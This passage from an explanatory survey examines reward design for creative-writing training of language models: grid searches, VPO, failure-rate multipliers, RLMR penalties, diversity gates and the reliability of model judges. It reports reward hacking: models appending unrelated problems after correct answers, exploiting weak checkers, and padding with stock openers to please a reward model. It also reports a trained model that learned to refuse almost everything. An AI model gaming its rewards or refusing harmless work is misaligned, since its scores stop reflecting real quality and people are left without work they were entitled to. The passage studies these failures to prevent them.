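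Bradley and colleagues scored each grid by adding up the best rating in every cell, so the maximum for poetry was 250. Their search scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. The search still left some cells empty, including those for limericks. Telling GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for solved this, but the search then did only about as well as asking for poems in randomly chosen forms and tones. When a user can name the cells in advance, asking for each one may be enough.

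The grid doesn't guarantee adherence either. GPT-4 assigns each poem to the closest form, so a poem in the limerick cell might not have five lines. If GPT-4 rated the seven unrhymed lines about the cat highly and classified them as closest to a limerick, they could replace a real limerick.

Human ratings were less favourable to the search than the automatic scores. For opinions and stories, people gave the search's texts a combined score for quality and variety of 0.772, against 0.767 for texts from a fixed prompt with no search. But the fixed prompt's texts had a higher average quality rating, 4.13 against 3.90. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, but they didn't know which method had produced each text.

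Some of the gap may arise because the search favours texts that the judge model overrates. The model's quality scores mostly agreed with people's, but the agreement weakened for the highest scores, between 0.995 and 1. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell will collect many texts from that range.

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports a creative-writing score of 63.3, which is 41.3% higher than the 44.8 for Bradley and colleagues' method. Its method also filled about 41% more cells, covering 52% of the grid against 37%. If the score again adds up the quality in each cell, nearly all the improvement came from filling more cells, and the average quality of a filled cell was almost the same for both methods.

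### Training a model to offer several compromises

A grid search doesn't change the model, but researchers have also trained language models to produce different compromises on request. The user supplies a weight for each component, such as 0.3 for originality and 0.7 for adherence, and the model adjusts its answer accordingly. The user still chooses the compromise, but does so before seeing any answers.

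*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that a single model is appealing because training a separate one for every set of weights takes a lot of compute when users want many different compromises. Another approach, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward component and then averages the models' parameters. *One Model for All* (2026) compares several such methods by hypervolume, but points out that a higher reward isn't always better when the aim is control, since a user who asks for very little originality should get very little.

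A model that maximises a weighted sum still can't return B, but its answers are on the Pareto front as long as every weight is above zero. If the weight for originality is zero, A ties with an equally correct but less original answer, and the model may return either.

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train a model to offer several compromises at once, without asking for weights. Their method, VPO, has the model write three answers in a row, so that it can take the earlier ones into account. The training program scores each answer separately on every component and draws many random sets of weights. For each set of weights, it takes the total of whichever answer does best. The average of these totals is the reward for all three answers together, and GRPO compares it with the rewards of other groups of three. For originality $o$ and adherence $a$, the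 reward for a group $S$ is

$$R(S) = \int_0^1 \max_{y \in S}\,\bigl[\,w\,o(y) + (1-w)\,a(y)\,\bigr]\,dw$$

Three copies of A score only 0.60, because A does badly whenever originality has a high weight. Here is how VPO would reward some groups of our answers, next to their hypervolumes from zero:

| Group | VPO reward | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.600 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | 0.775 | 0.50 |
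| A, C, D | 0.788 | 0.41 |

VPO rewards the group with D more than the group with B. B adds nothing because it never has the highest weighted sum, while D does whenever originality has a weight above 0.75. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove more generally that their reward never requires an answer like B. They acknowledge that the method may not suit a later search that combines the components differently, such as by multiplying them. For originality and adherence, the random weights would also have to exclude extreme values, or the model would earn credit for answers that ignore the request.

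The researchers had a different purpose in mind. They wanted a varied pool of answers for a search program, which then makes the final choice using one fixed set of weights. In one experiment, a model planned routes through mazes, with separate rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. In another, on a set of reading questions called MuSiQue, it had to find the relevant paragraphs and give the answer. The table shows the average score of the best answer out of 3 or 30:

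| Training | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.714 | 0.310 | 0.423 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| Max@k, trained for the best of several | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| VPO | 0.512 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.832 |

In the mazes, the model trained with GRPO gained nothing from 27 extra attempts, because its routes had become almost identical. VPO did better, even though the final choice used the same weights that GRPO had trained on. The researchers think VPO retains unpromising strategies long enough for training to improve them. But with 30 attempts, the untrained model beat every trained one in the mazes, so no training method preserved all the useful variety the model started with.

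They also trained a maze model that received the weights as part of its input, much like the models that users control. It learned to ignore the weights and scored 0.205 whatever their values. Giving a model different weights therefore doesn't guarantee different compromises.

VPO is less suited to anyone who wants only one answer. On a set of programming problems, GRPO did better on a single attempt, and VPO overtook it only as the number of attempts grew. VPO also needs components that conflict with one another. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, the researchers used five quality ratings that nearly always rose and fell together, and VPO did no better than ordinary training. Originality and adherence conflict much more often, but none of these experiments measured originality.

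## When should a requirement be a constraint and not part of the score?

The rule "maximise originality subject to adherence of at least 0.5" makes adherence a constraint. It has this effect on the four answers from the comparison of sums and products:

| Answer | Originality | Adherence | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | No |
| D | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |

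B wins because it is the more original of the two answers that pass. Multiplying the scores also selected B, but the pass mark excludes C no matter how original it is.

The drawback is that the rule considers only whether an answer's adherence reaches the mark, and ignores all other differences in adherence. An answer that met every requirement and scored 0.49 for originality would lose to B. A requirement therefore makes a good constraint when an output that misses it is useless to the user and there is a reliable way to check it. Requiring code to run meets these conditions much better than requiring a happy tone, which makes a poor constraint.

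### Pass marks and limits on the failure rate

Instead of applying a pass mark to each output, a designer can limit how often a generator fails, for example to 10% of its outputs. If failure still means adherence below 0.5, the most original generator within that limit produces B nine times out of ten and D the tenth time, for an average originality of 0.55. Its failures are D rather than C because D is more original and the limit restricts only how often the generator fails, not how badly.

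A limit on average adherence is looser still. If the average only has to reach 0.5, the most original mix is two A answers and five C answers in every seven. Average originality is then 0.70, but all five C answers would fall below the pass mark. CDAT's minimum test has the same weakness because it applies to a model's average.

When a user receives only one answer, that answer should have to meet a pass mark. In training, a limit on the failure rate is more realistic, because a language model always gives some probability to bad outputs. A designer can use both by training the model under this limit and then discarding any output that fails.

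The usual way to enforce the limit is to charge for each failure and keep adjusting the price. The reward for an output with originality $o$ becomes

$$r = o - \lambda f$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output fails and 0 if it passes, and $\lambda$ is the price, called a multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(F - L)\bigr)$$

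Here $F$ is the failure rate in that round, $L$ is the limit, and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises when $F$ is above $L$ and falls when $F$ is below $L$.

Suppose $L$ is 0.1, $\eta$ is 0.5, the penalty starts at zero, and the generator always gives the answer with the highest reward. It gives D twice, which raises the penalty to 0.45 and then to 0.90. D's reward is then only 0.10, so the generator switches to B. The penalty falls by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.45, when the generator gives D once and the penalty returns to 0.90. This cycle repeats, so the generator fails in one round out of ten, which is exactly the limit (assuming it chooses B in the tie at 0.50). A fixed penalty could achieve this only at the tie, because the generator would give D every time below 0.50 and B every time above it.

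Real models change more gradually than this, but the advantage for the designer is much the same, because choosing an acceptable failure rate is easier than guessing the weight that would produce it. The KL penalty doesn't set a target failure rate, and it preserved the line structure of Llama's poems only as a side effect of keeping the model close to the original model.

### Novelty search with a minimum standard

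Evolutionary search used this kind of constraint well before language models did. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had developed novelty search, which ignores the goal and keeps whatever behaves most differently from everything found so far. In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), they added a minimal criterion, a basic standard that a candidate must meet to earn any credit for novelty. They compared this to natural evolution, where every species has to survive and reproduce but does so in its own way. In two experiments with simulated robots in mazes, the new method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a search that rewarded progress towards the goal.

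A minimal criterion gives no guidance when no candidate meets it, because every candidate then scores zero. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius worked on this problem in *Constrained Novelty Search* (2015) with strategy game levels. Each level was a small map with bases and resources, and it was playable only if paths connected them.

One method for generating game levels keeps two populations, one of playable levels and one of unplayable levels. It selects the playable levels for novelty. One version selects the unplayable levels for how close they are to being playable, and another selects them for novelty too. Each new level joins the playable or unplayable population depending on whether it can be played, so an unplayable level can have playable descendants.

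Under some conditions, the two-population methods produced larger and more diverse sets of playable levels than earlier novelty search methods, both constrained and unconstrained. The best method depended on the search space and on how the program altered the maps. Guaranteeing the playable population a good share of the offspring helped in every case.

### A penalty that puts violations below average

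GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. An answer that breaks the rules can therefore get a positive advantage even if it ranks below every answer that follows them, as long as enough of the group is worse.

The method in *RLMR*, which a team mostly from Tencent posted in August 2025, prevents this. One model rates the writing, and another draws up a checklist from the request and checks the response against every item. A response that misses any item counts as a violation and loses $\delta$ points. The aim is to make $\delta$ large enough that even the best-written violation scores at least $\gamma$ points below the group's mean.

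Suppose the group has $n$ responses with original rewards $r_1$ to $r_n$, that $k$ of them are violations, and that the highest reward among the violations is $r_{\max}$. The penalty also lowers the mean, so the condition is

$$r_{\max} - \delta \le \frac{\sum r_i - k\delta}{n} - \gamma$$

Multiplying by $n$ and collecting the terms with $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum r_i}{n - k}$$

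In the researchers' example, there are three responses with a total reward of 19. One is a violation with a reward of 8, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is then

$$\delta = \frac{3 \times 8 + 3 \times 1 - 19}{3 - 1} = 4$$

The score of the response that breaks the rules drops from 8 to 4. This lowers the total from 19 to 15 and the mean to 5, so that response is now one point below the mean. Of the two responses that follow the rules, one is above the mean and the other is below it because its writing is poor, so following the rules doesn't guarantee a positive advantage.

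The limerick group from the start of the report shows what this does to a very original violation. Answers A and B are limericks, while C (the seven unrhymed lines) and D (the remark about the weather) are not. With $\gamma$ at 1, the penalty is 16:

| Answer | Original reward | Reward after penalty | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | −0.2 | +0.74 |
| B | 9 | 9 | +0.2 | +0.95 |
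| C | 15 | −1 | +1.4 | −0.11 |
| D | 1 | −15 | −1.4 | −1.59 |

Training now makes both limericks more likely. It makes C only slightly less likely, because the formula guarantees one point below the mean and the penalty has widened the group's spread. The wider spread also halves the difference between the two limericks, so training distinguishes less between good and ordinary answers that follow the rules.

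*RLMR* compares its method with equal weighting, which scales the writing reward and the pass-or-fail check to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. A response that follows the rules then scores at least 0.5 and a violation at most 0.5. Equal weighting therefore never ranks a violation above a response that follows the rules, which is enough for best-of-N sampling. In training, however, it can still give a violation a positive advantage. Suppose one response follows the rules and has a writing score of 0.4, while three violations have writing scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.325, so the best-written violation gets an advantage of +0.47 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. The penalty in *RLMR* would make that advantage negative.

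These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval win rate | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Checklist only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal weighting | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

The first two tests use judge models to assess writing. WriteEval is the harder of the two, because each response has to beat one that human experts picked from the outputs of six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions.

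Training on a single reward worsened the qualities that reward didn't measure. RLMR outperformed both the original model and equal weighting on all four tests. Across the four models in the study, it beat equal weighting in 15 of 16 comparisons, all except ComplexBench with a small DeepSeek model.

The paper gives two different WritingBench scores for training on the writing reward alone, 7.05 in the results table and 6.35 in the text. If 6.35 is correct, that training hardly improved the writing. RLMR's score is higher than both.

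RLMR also differed from standard GRPO by discarding groups of responses the model couldn't learn from, such as those where every response failed the checklist, and drawing new prompts to replace them. Without this step, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only 0.21 above equal weighting, but its IFEval score was 87.14%. If the equal-weighting run also lacked this step, the penalty accounts for the improvement in instruction-following, and discarding those groups accounts for most of the improvement in writing.

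When the writing reward was used alone, much of what went wrong was due to length. Responses grew to over 1,400 tokens on average, which makes it hard to meet a word limit or an instruction to be brief. A direct length penalty might have prevented some of the problems.

The writing reward measures overall quality, including emotional depth and coherence as well as originality. The experiment therefore shows that a constraint can protect requirements when a generator is optimised for better writing in general. Requirements could be harder to protect when it is optimised for originality alone, because conventional form directly lowers an originality score.

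### Gates on diversity and novelty

A gate gives credit for originality or diversity only to outputs that pass a test. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses one in a training method called MoDA. The model answers each prompt six times, once under each of six numbered roles (such as "You are role 3"). Each answer earns a diversity reward based on how far it is in meaning from the closest of the other five, but only if it meets a quality threshold.

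The mark is different for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes five answers to the prompt, and a reward model scores them. The mark is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average scores, and $\alpha$ sets how demanding the gate is. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the mark is 3.5. Four of the five original answers would pass, so this gate mainly excludes answers about as bad as the model's worst.

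A single minimum score for all prompts would work less well, because reward models score some kinds of request higher than others. The same minimum could be trivial to meet for one prompt and impossible for another.

Quality also earns a separate reward, which varies smoothly above and below the gate's threshold, so an answer that fails the gate can still earn more by improving in quality. Answers that are too long, use the wrong language, or contain stray role labels receive further penalties.

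The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the gate and with plain sums of quality and diversity. The table shows average accuracy on seven general tests when the model answered under its numbered roles, and diversity on open-ended prompts:

| Reward | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
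| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate, diversity weight 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With a diversity weight of 100, the model is useless without the gate. The sum with a weight of 1 comes much closer to the gated model, with 68.0% accuracy and slightly less diversity. The gate's main benefit seems to be that it makes a poor choice of weight far less harmful.

The size of the diversity gain is less clear. In the main results, MoDA has a diversity of 0.482 on the same prompts, but the researchers trained that model for twice as long as the versions in the ablation. Yet MoDA without the roles has the same 73.2% accuracy in both sets of results, so it isn't obvious which version the ablation used.

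The gate depends on the reward model, which favoured long answers. Another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open its answers with phrases such as "As a model", and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing these openings raised the score to only about 3.3. GLM-4-9B also mixed languages so badly that the researchers had to increase the language penalty sharply.

Quality on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.90 to 3.39 for the version of Qwen that reasons before answering, although its answers became much more diverse. Greater diversity should raise this benchmark's quality score, so the fall is worse than it looks. Quality rose for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning.

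A varied answer can pass while meeting the request only loosely. For example, when asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original Qwen named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. All six are real books, but some rarely appear on such lists, and the repetition of "night" suggests that part of the variety came from the wording of titles.

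Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, apply a stricter gate in mathematics, where only a correct answer can earn credit for novelty:

$$\text{bonus} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times (1 - \text{similarity to the nearest earlier answer})$$

They add this bonus, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ in RLMR), after GRPO calculates the advantages. If they added it to the reward beforehand, subtracting the mean reward would remove part of the bonus, and differences in novelty would change the standard deviation and therefore how much correctness affects the advantages.

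If all six answers in a group are correct, ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal, but the bonus gives the most unusual answer the largest advantage. If three of the six are correct, the correct answers start with an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones with −1, and novelty cannot raise a wrong answer's advantage above −1.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the novelty bonus raised average accuracy on six sets of competition-style problems from 47.1% with GRPO to 51.1%. It also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also reuses failed attempts, reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

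Hu and colleagues then varied the weight of the bonus in the full method:

| Weight of novelty | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At a weight of 5, the model did worse than with no novelty bonus, even though wrong answers never received one. The gate stops novelty from compensating for a wrong answer, but novelty can still dominate the choice between correct ones. If one correct answer has a novelty of 0.4 and another 0.1, a weight of 5 separates them by 1.5 points, nearly as much as the 2 points between right and wrong answers in the group above. Training may then favour odd solutions that happened to work.

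A check on the final answer also doesn't stop a model from adding an unrelated problem after the right answer, as DQO's model did. A larger novelty weight would increase the reward for this exploit.

### Does it help to add originality last?

A designer might avoid the conflict by teaching the requirements before rewarding originality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) did this for short stories, adding a new criterion every 100 training steps until there were thirteen. Prompt alignment came first, followed by plot and character. Originality came last, at step 1,200, so that training wouldn't increase novelty at the expense of coherence.

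The original model compares every pair of stories in a group on each criterion in use, and a story's reward on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally.

The researchers later tried three random orders. The table gives win rates against the untrained Qwen3-4B on two writing benchmarks, and a score on a third that tests, among other things, whether stories include the elements the prompt required:

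| Order | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, originality last | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| Random 1 | 73.9% | 51.4% | 80.9 |
| Random 2 | 79.6% | 62.1% | 80.2 |
| Random 3 | 81.0% | 72.1% | 80.2 |

The random orders did at least as well as the planned one on FictionBench, but two of the three did worse on Creative Writing v3. FictionBench uses only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. Each random order also moved all thirteen criteria, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moving originality alone. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the gains come from focusing on one criterion at a time and not from any particular order, which seems fair.

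Teaching a requirement first doesn't make it a constraint if its weight later shrinks, which helps explain why adding originality last does little to protect the earlier criteria. When originality is added, it takes half the weight, and each of the twelve earlier criteria keeps 1/24, or about 4%. Prompt alignment, which started with all the weight, then counts for a twelfth as much as originality.

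### Making novelty the constraint

Originality can also be the constraint, with adherence as the score. The rule "maximise adherence subject to originality of at least 0.5" again picks B from the four answers. This version is attractive for training because once an output is original enough, making it stranger brings no extra reward.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with research ideas in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (This is not the Chen who wrote the DQO paper.) They had AI agents invent training methods to correct faults in small language models, such as sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents tried many methods in turn and kept improving the ones that scored best on a set of safety benchmarks.

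In two extra runs, an agent could train a method only if a judge model searched the web for earlier work and then rated the method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The rating was based on whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably come up with the idea. A rejected proposal used up one attempt, but the agent could submit as many proposals as it liked.

| Fault | Novelty of best method, no filter | With filter | Human ideas |
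|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | 36 |
| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | 41 |

With the filter, the benchmark score was higher for sycophancy and about the same for power seeking. The researchers also tested the winning methods in open-ended conversations designed to provoke each fault. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

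This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each fault had only one filtered run. Unlimited resubmission also gives an agent many chances to find wording that the judge rates as surprising. The winning methods did at least have to work on the benchmarks, and a surprising description alone wouldn't make them work.

### What if the checker is wrong?

A constraint depends heavily on its checker, and the chance of wrongly rejecting a good output grows with each check it has to pass. If a request has ten requirements and each check is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect answer passes all ten with probability $0.97^{10}$, or about 0.74, so about a quarter of perfect answers would fail. Under RLMR, each of these would get a negative advantage, and the size of the penalty would depend on the best-written one.

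False alarms can also make a limit on the failure rate impossible to meet. If the limit is 10% and the checker wrongly fails 12% of good outputs, even a generator that always meets the requirement seems to exceed the limit. The multiplier then rises in every round until originality has almost no effect on what the model learns.

A checker can also wrongly pass bad outputs, and LIFT's experiment on IFTrain showed how far a model can exploit a checker that doesn't test the task itself. A strict rule makes such an exploit more valuable because passing is all that matters.

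When a check measures the right thing, it can catch the outputs that a score would favour. Chen and colleagues also had agents train a model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. A gate rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In runs that optimised a single benchmark, HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. Some of the rejected methods had taught the model to refuse almost everything.

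The same study allows for noise in its check on general ability. A method fails only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lies entirely below the original model's score. This prevents most false alarms, but a small real decline can go undetected.

### Near misses and groups where everything fails

A pass mark fails a haiku with one extra syllable just as it fails a page of prose. *RLMR* defends this by arguing that in creative writing, meeting only some of the constraints is functionally the same as complete failure, but its own case study suggests otherwise. A doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter that opens and closes with two exact sentences. The reply from the model trained only for writing quality omits the required opening and gets 3 points, while the reply from the model trained with equal weighting includes both sentences but is formulaic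 and gets 2. The doctor could add the missing sentence in a few seconds, but making a dull letter warm would take longer.

The game-level searches kept nearly playable maps because a single change can make one playable. A training reward can similarly give partial credit to outputs that fail the requirement, provided that the best failing output always scores less than the worst passing one. As the equal-weighting example showed, GRPO would still need another rule to stop the best failing outputs from getting positive advantages.

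RLMR's formula doesn't work for groups in which every response fails. It divides by the number of responses that pass, which is zero in these groups, and no penalty could put every response below the group's own mean. The researchers discard these groups, so the model learns nothing from the requests that are hardest for it.

How often all four poems in a group fail depends on the pass rate. The untrained Llama passed on line structure 36% of the time, so if every request were equally hard, all four poems would fail in about 17% of groups. When it was trained without a KL penalty, its pass rate fell to 8%, and on the same assumption about 72% of groups would fail completely. A constraint is therefore much more useful when it applies from the start of training than when it is added after the model has stopped following the required structure.

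Discarding groups and drawing new ones also takes computing time. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, DAPO, which resamples in this way, generated answers for 392,000 prompts, compared with 136,000 for their own method. DAPO also solved fewer problems within sixteen attempts (63.6% compared with 73.2%).

Their alternative is to reuse failed attempts. When every answer to a problem is wrong, the program cuts the attempts into partial solutions and picks one where the model was, on average, least uncertain about its next token. The model continues from that partial solution in a later round. In a test on 600 partial solutions, uncertainty was the best of 21 predictors of eventual success, but it correlated only weakly with success (−0.229 within each problem).

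Reusing failures without the novelty bonus raised accuracy by only 0.9 points and slightly lowered the share of problems solved within sixteen attempts. The method might suit poetry less well than mathematics, because the opening for which a model's uncertainty is lowest is likely to be a stock one. It could recover the limerick form by starting every poem with "There once was a man".

### Requirements that resist a yes or no

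Style is hard to use as a constraint because there is often no natural threshold for passing. People can usually say which of two poems is happier more easily than whether either is happy enough. They still disagree on some comparisons. When three professional annotators compared stories for Motwani and colleagues, all three agreed on the better one in 70.8% of cases.

The same study offers some evidence that subjective criteria work better when the judge compares responses. When the judge gave each story an absolute score instead of comparing pairs, the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the gain over the base model fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to the type of criterion. A judge can fairly easily check a single response to see if it lists all the side effects of a treatment, but whether a story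 has a clear plot structure is more a matter of judgement.

A pass mark is an absolute judgement, so it suits the number of lines in a limerick better than its humour. MoDA's gate offers a compromise for qualities like humour, because it bases the pass mark on the original model's answers to the same prompt. A designer could require a limerick to be at least as funny as the original model's typical limerick on that subject, without deciding how funny a limerick should be. If the original model's limericks were never funny, however, the mark would be easy to pass and would do little to protect humour.

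## How can an evaluator tell whether a gain in creativity is real?

A rise in a creativity score is convincing when readers also see an improvement and results also improve on tests not used in training. The score alone is weak evidence, because expert writers find that most highly novel wording is uncreative, and model judges sometimes rate nonsense highly.

### Do people find novel wording creative?

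Arkadiy Saakyan and colleagues compared word-sequence novelty with expert opinion in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They hired 26 professional writers to closely read passages of about 400 words. In the main study, 50 passages came from *New Yorker* fiction. Two open models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and OLMo-2 with 32 billion, generated another 50 from summaries of the same stories.

The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. The study collected 8,618 judgements of 2,783 expressions, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The researchers then calculated how rare each expression's word sequences were in the OLMo models' training data.

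Rarer wording was more likely to be creative, and a rise of one standard deviation in novelty nearly doubled the odds. But even in the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of the judgements were negative, and about 79% of the distinct expressions struck none of the writers as creative. A reward for rare wording would therefore go to about ten uncreative expressions for every creative one. This doesn't mean that rare wording is worse than common wording, because creative expressions are rare at every level of novelty (only 7% of all judgements called an expression novel).

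The measure also gave low scores to some good writing. About a quarter of the creative expressions, such as "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", had below-average novelty. The words in that line are ordinary, but the writer who praised it liked its physicality and foreshadowing.

More novel expressions made sense in context less often in the models' passages, while novelty had no detectable effect in the human passages. Each extra standard deviation of novelty multiplied the odds of making sense by 0.84 for OLMo and 0.62 for OLMo-2. If 90% of OLMo-2's expressions made sense at one level of novelty, about 85% would do so one standard deviation higher. The trend was similar for GPT-5, which described someone saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", and for Claude, but five passages from each were too few to be sure.

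Results for whole stories are no better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* collected human ratings of 200 stories, half written by people and half by five language models. The Creativity Index, which is based on the novelty of word sequences, had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity. Readers tended to rate stories with higher average surprisal slightly lower.

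The index did better in another test by Saakyan and colleagues, where it helped predict which of two imitations of a famous author experts would prefer. A person wrote one imitation in each pair and a model wrote the other, so the index may have worked partly by distinguishing human writing from model writing. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that the index and several other measures perform inconsistently across creative tasks, so a measure that works for one kind of writing needs to be checked again for another.

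### Creative stories that readers don't enjoy

Even a measure that matched readers' sense of originality could be the wrong thing to maximise on its own, because readers also want other things from a story. In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) asked 115 people to each read one of 12 stories written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Readers rated the story's creativity and how much they enjoyed it, then scored 11 features such as surprise and logical flow.

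The researchers used the features to predict each rating. A weight is the expected change in the rating, in standard deviations, when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

| Feature | Weight for enjoyment | Weight for creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the topic | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Surprise | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Vocabulary | 0.09 | 0.44 |

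The two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated across all 11 features (−0.06), and the researchers conclude that creativity and enjoyment depend on largely different features.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The two ratings themselves were strongly correlated (0.76), and a correlation calculated from 11 pairs of weights is very uncertain. The paper's appendix also gives different weights for vocabulary (−0.11 for enjoyment and 0.18 for creativity). When the appendix groups the features into four components, emotional resonance has the largest weight for both ratings.

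In both sets of figures, adherence raised enjoyment but did little or nothing for creativity. The stories with a surreal tone, where the prompt encouraged novelty, scored highest for novelty and lowest for adherence. A reader asked only how creative a poem is may therefore give full marks to seven unrhymed lines that were supposed to be a limerick, so evaluators should ask about adherence separately.

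### How far can we trust a model judge?

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a judge specifically for stories. (They are not the group behind DARLING.) Their judge reads two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of both, and then picks the better one. The researchers trained it on professional screenwriters' choices and on pairs where several strong models agreed. They tested it on another 500 pairs that screenwriters had judged:

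| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Reward model that gives only a number | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Specialised judge with written analysis | 68.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the first reward model's result on 500 pairs could be chance. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, because human annotators also disagree. In the story comparisons by Motwani and colleagues, all three annotators agreed 70.8% of the time, so any two agreed about 80% of the time on average. Those were different stories, but the specialised judge probably falls short of a second human expert.

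The judge was good enough to improve a story-writing model. When people compared stories for 300 new prompts, they preferred the model trained with this judge in 59.1% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and preferred Gemini in 25.4%; the rest were ties. But the screenwriters had chosen the better story overall, considering plot, character and the outline, so the result is evidence that the stories were better, but not necessarily that they were more original.

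Judges do worse when they rate creativity itself. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, a model judge gave all 100 machine-written stories 5 out of 5 for creativity. Readers gave them 3.27 on average, about the same as they gave the human stories. If the judge's identical marks were the only reward, they would provide no training signal for GRPO. On the human stories, the judge's ratings for surprise had almost no relation to readers' ratings. Its creativity marks followed elaboration most closely, so using them as a reward could encourage a generator to add detail for its own sake.

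The German researcher Christoph Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 with deliberate nonsense, as reported in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with a plain text about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera, then made it more and more far-fetched. The models rated lines such as "Photons whispering prayers" highly for literary quality. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, doubted that people are very different from the models.

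Saakyan and colleagues found a more specific weakness when they asked models to find the expressions that the writers had called novel and those that didn't fit their context. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that are right with the share of the right expressions it finds, and has a maximum of 100. GPT-5 scored about 41 on novel expressions and about 14 on ill-fitting ones. Both results beat random selection, but a judge like this would miss most of the expressions that don't fit, even while noticing much of the originality in a text.

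### Adding penalties during training

Since nobody can list every flaw in advance, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for flaws while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, starts from a reward model trained on human preferences. It works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent outputs from 16 prompts. It sees their reward scores and whether each output beat its group's average.
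2. It looks for flaws in the outputs that training is reinforcing, and describes each flaw so that a judge could recognise it in a single output.
3. The program keeps a proposal only if the flaw appears in outputs for at least two prompts and no current penalty covers it. It adds at most one penalty at a time.
4. A smaller model checks every new output against the current list.
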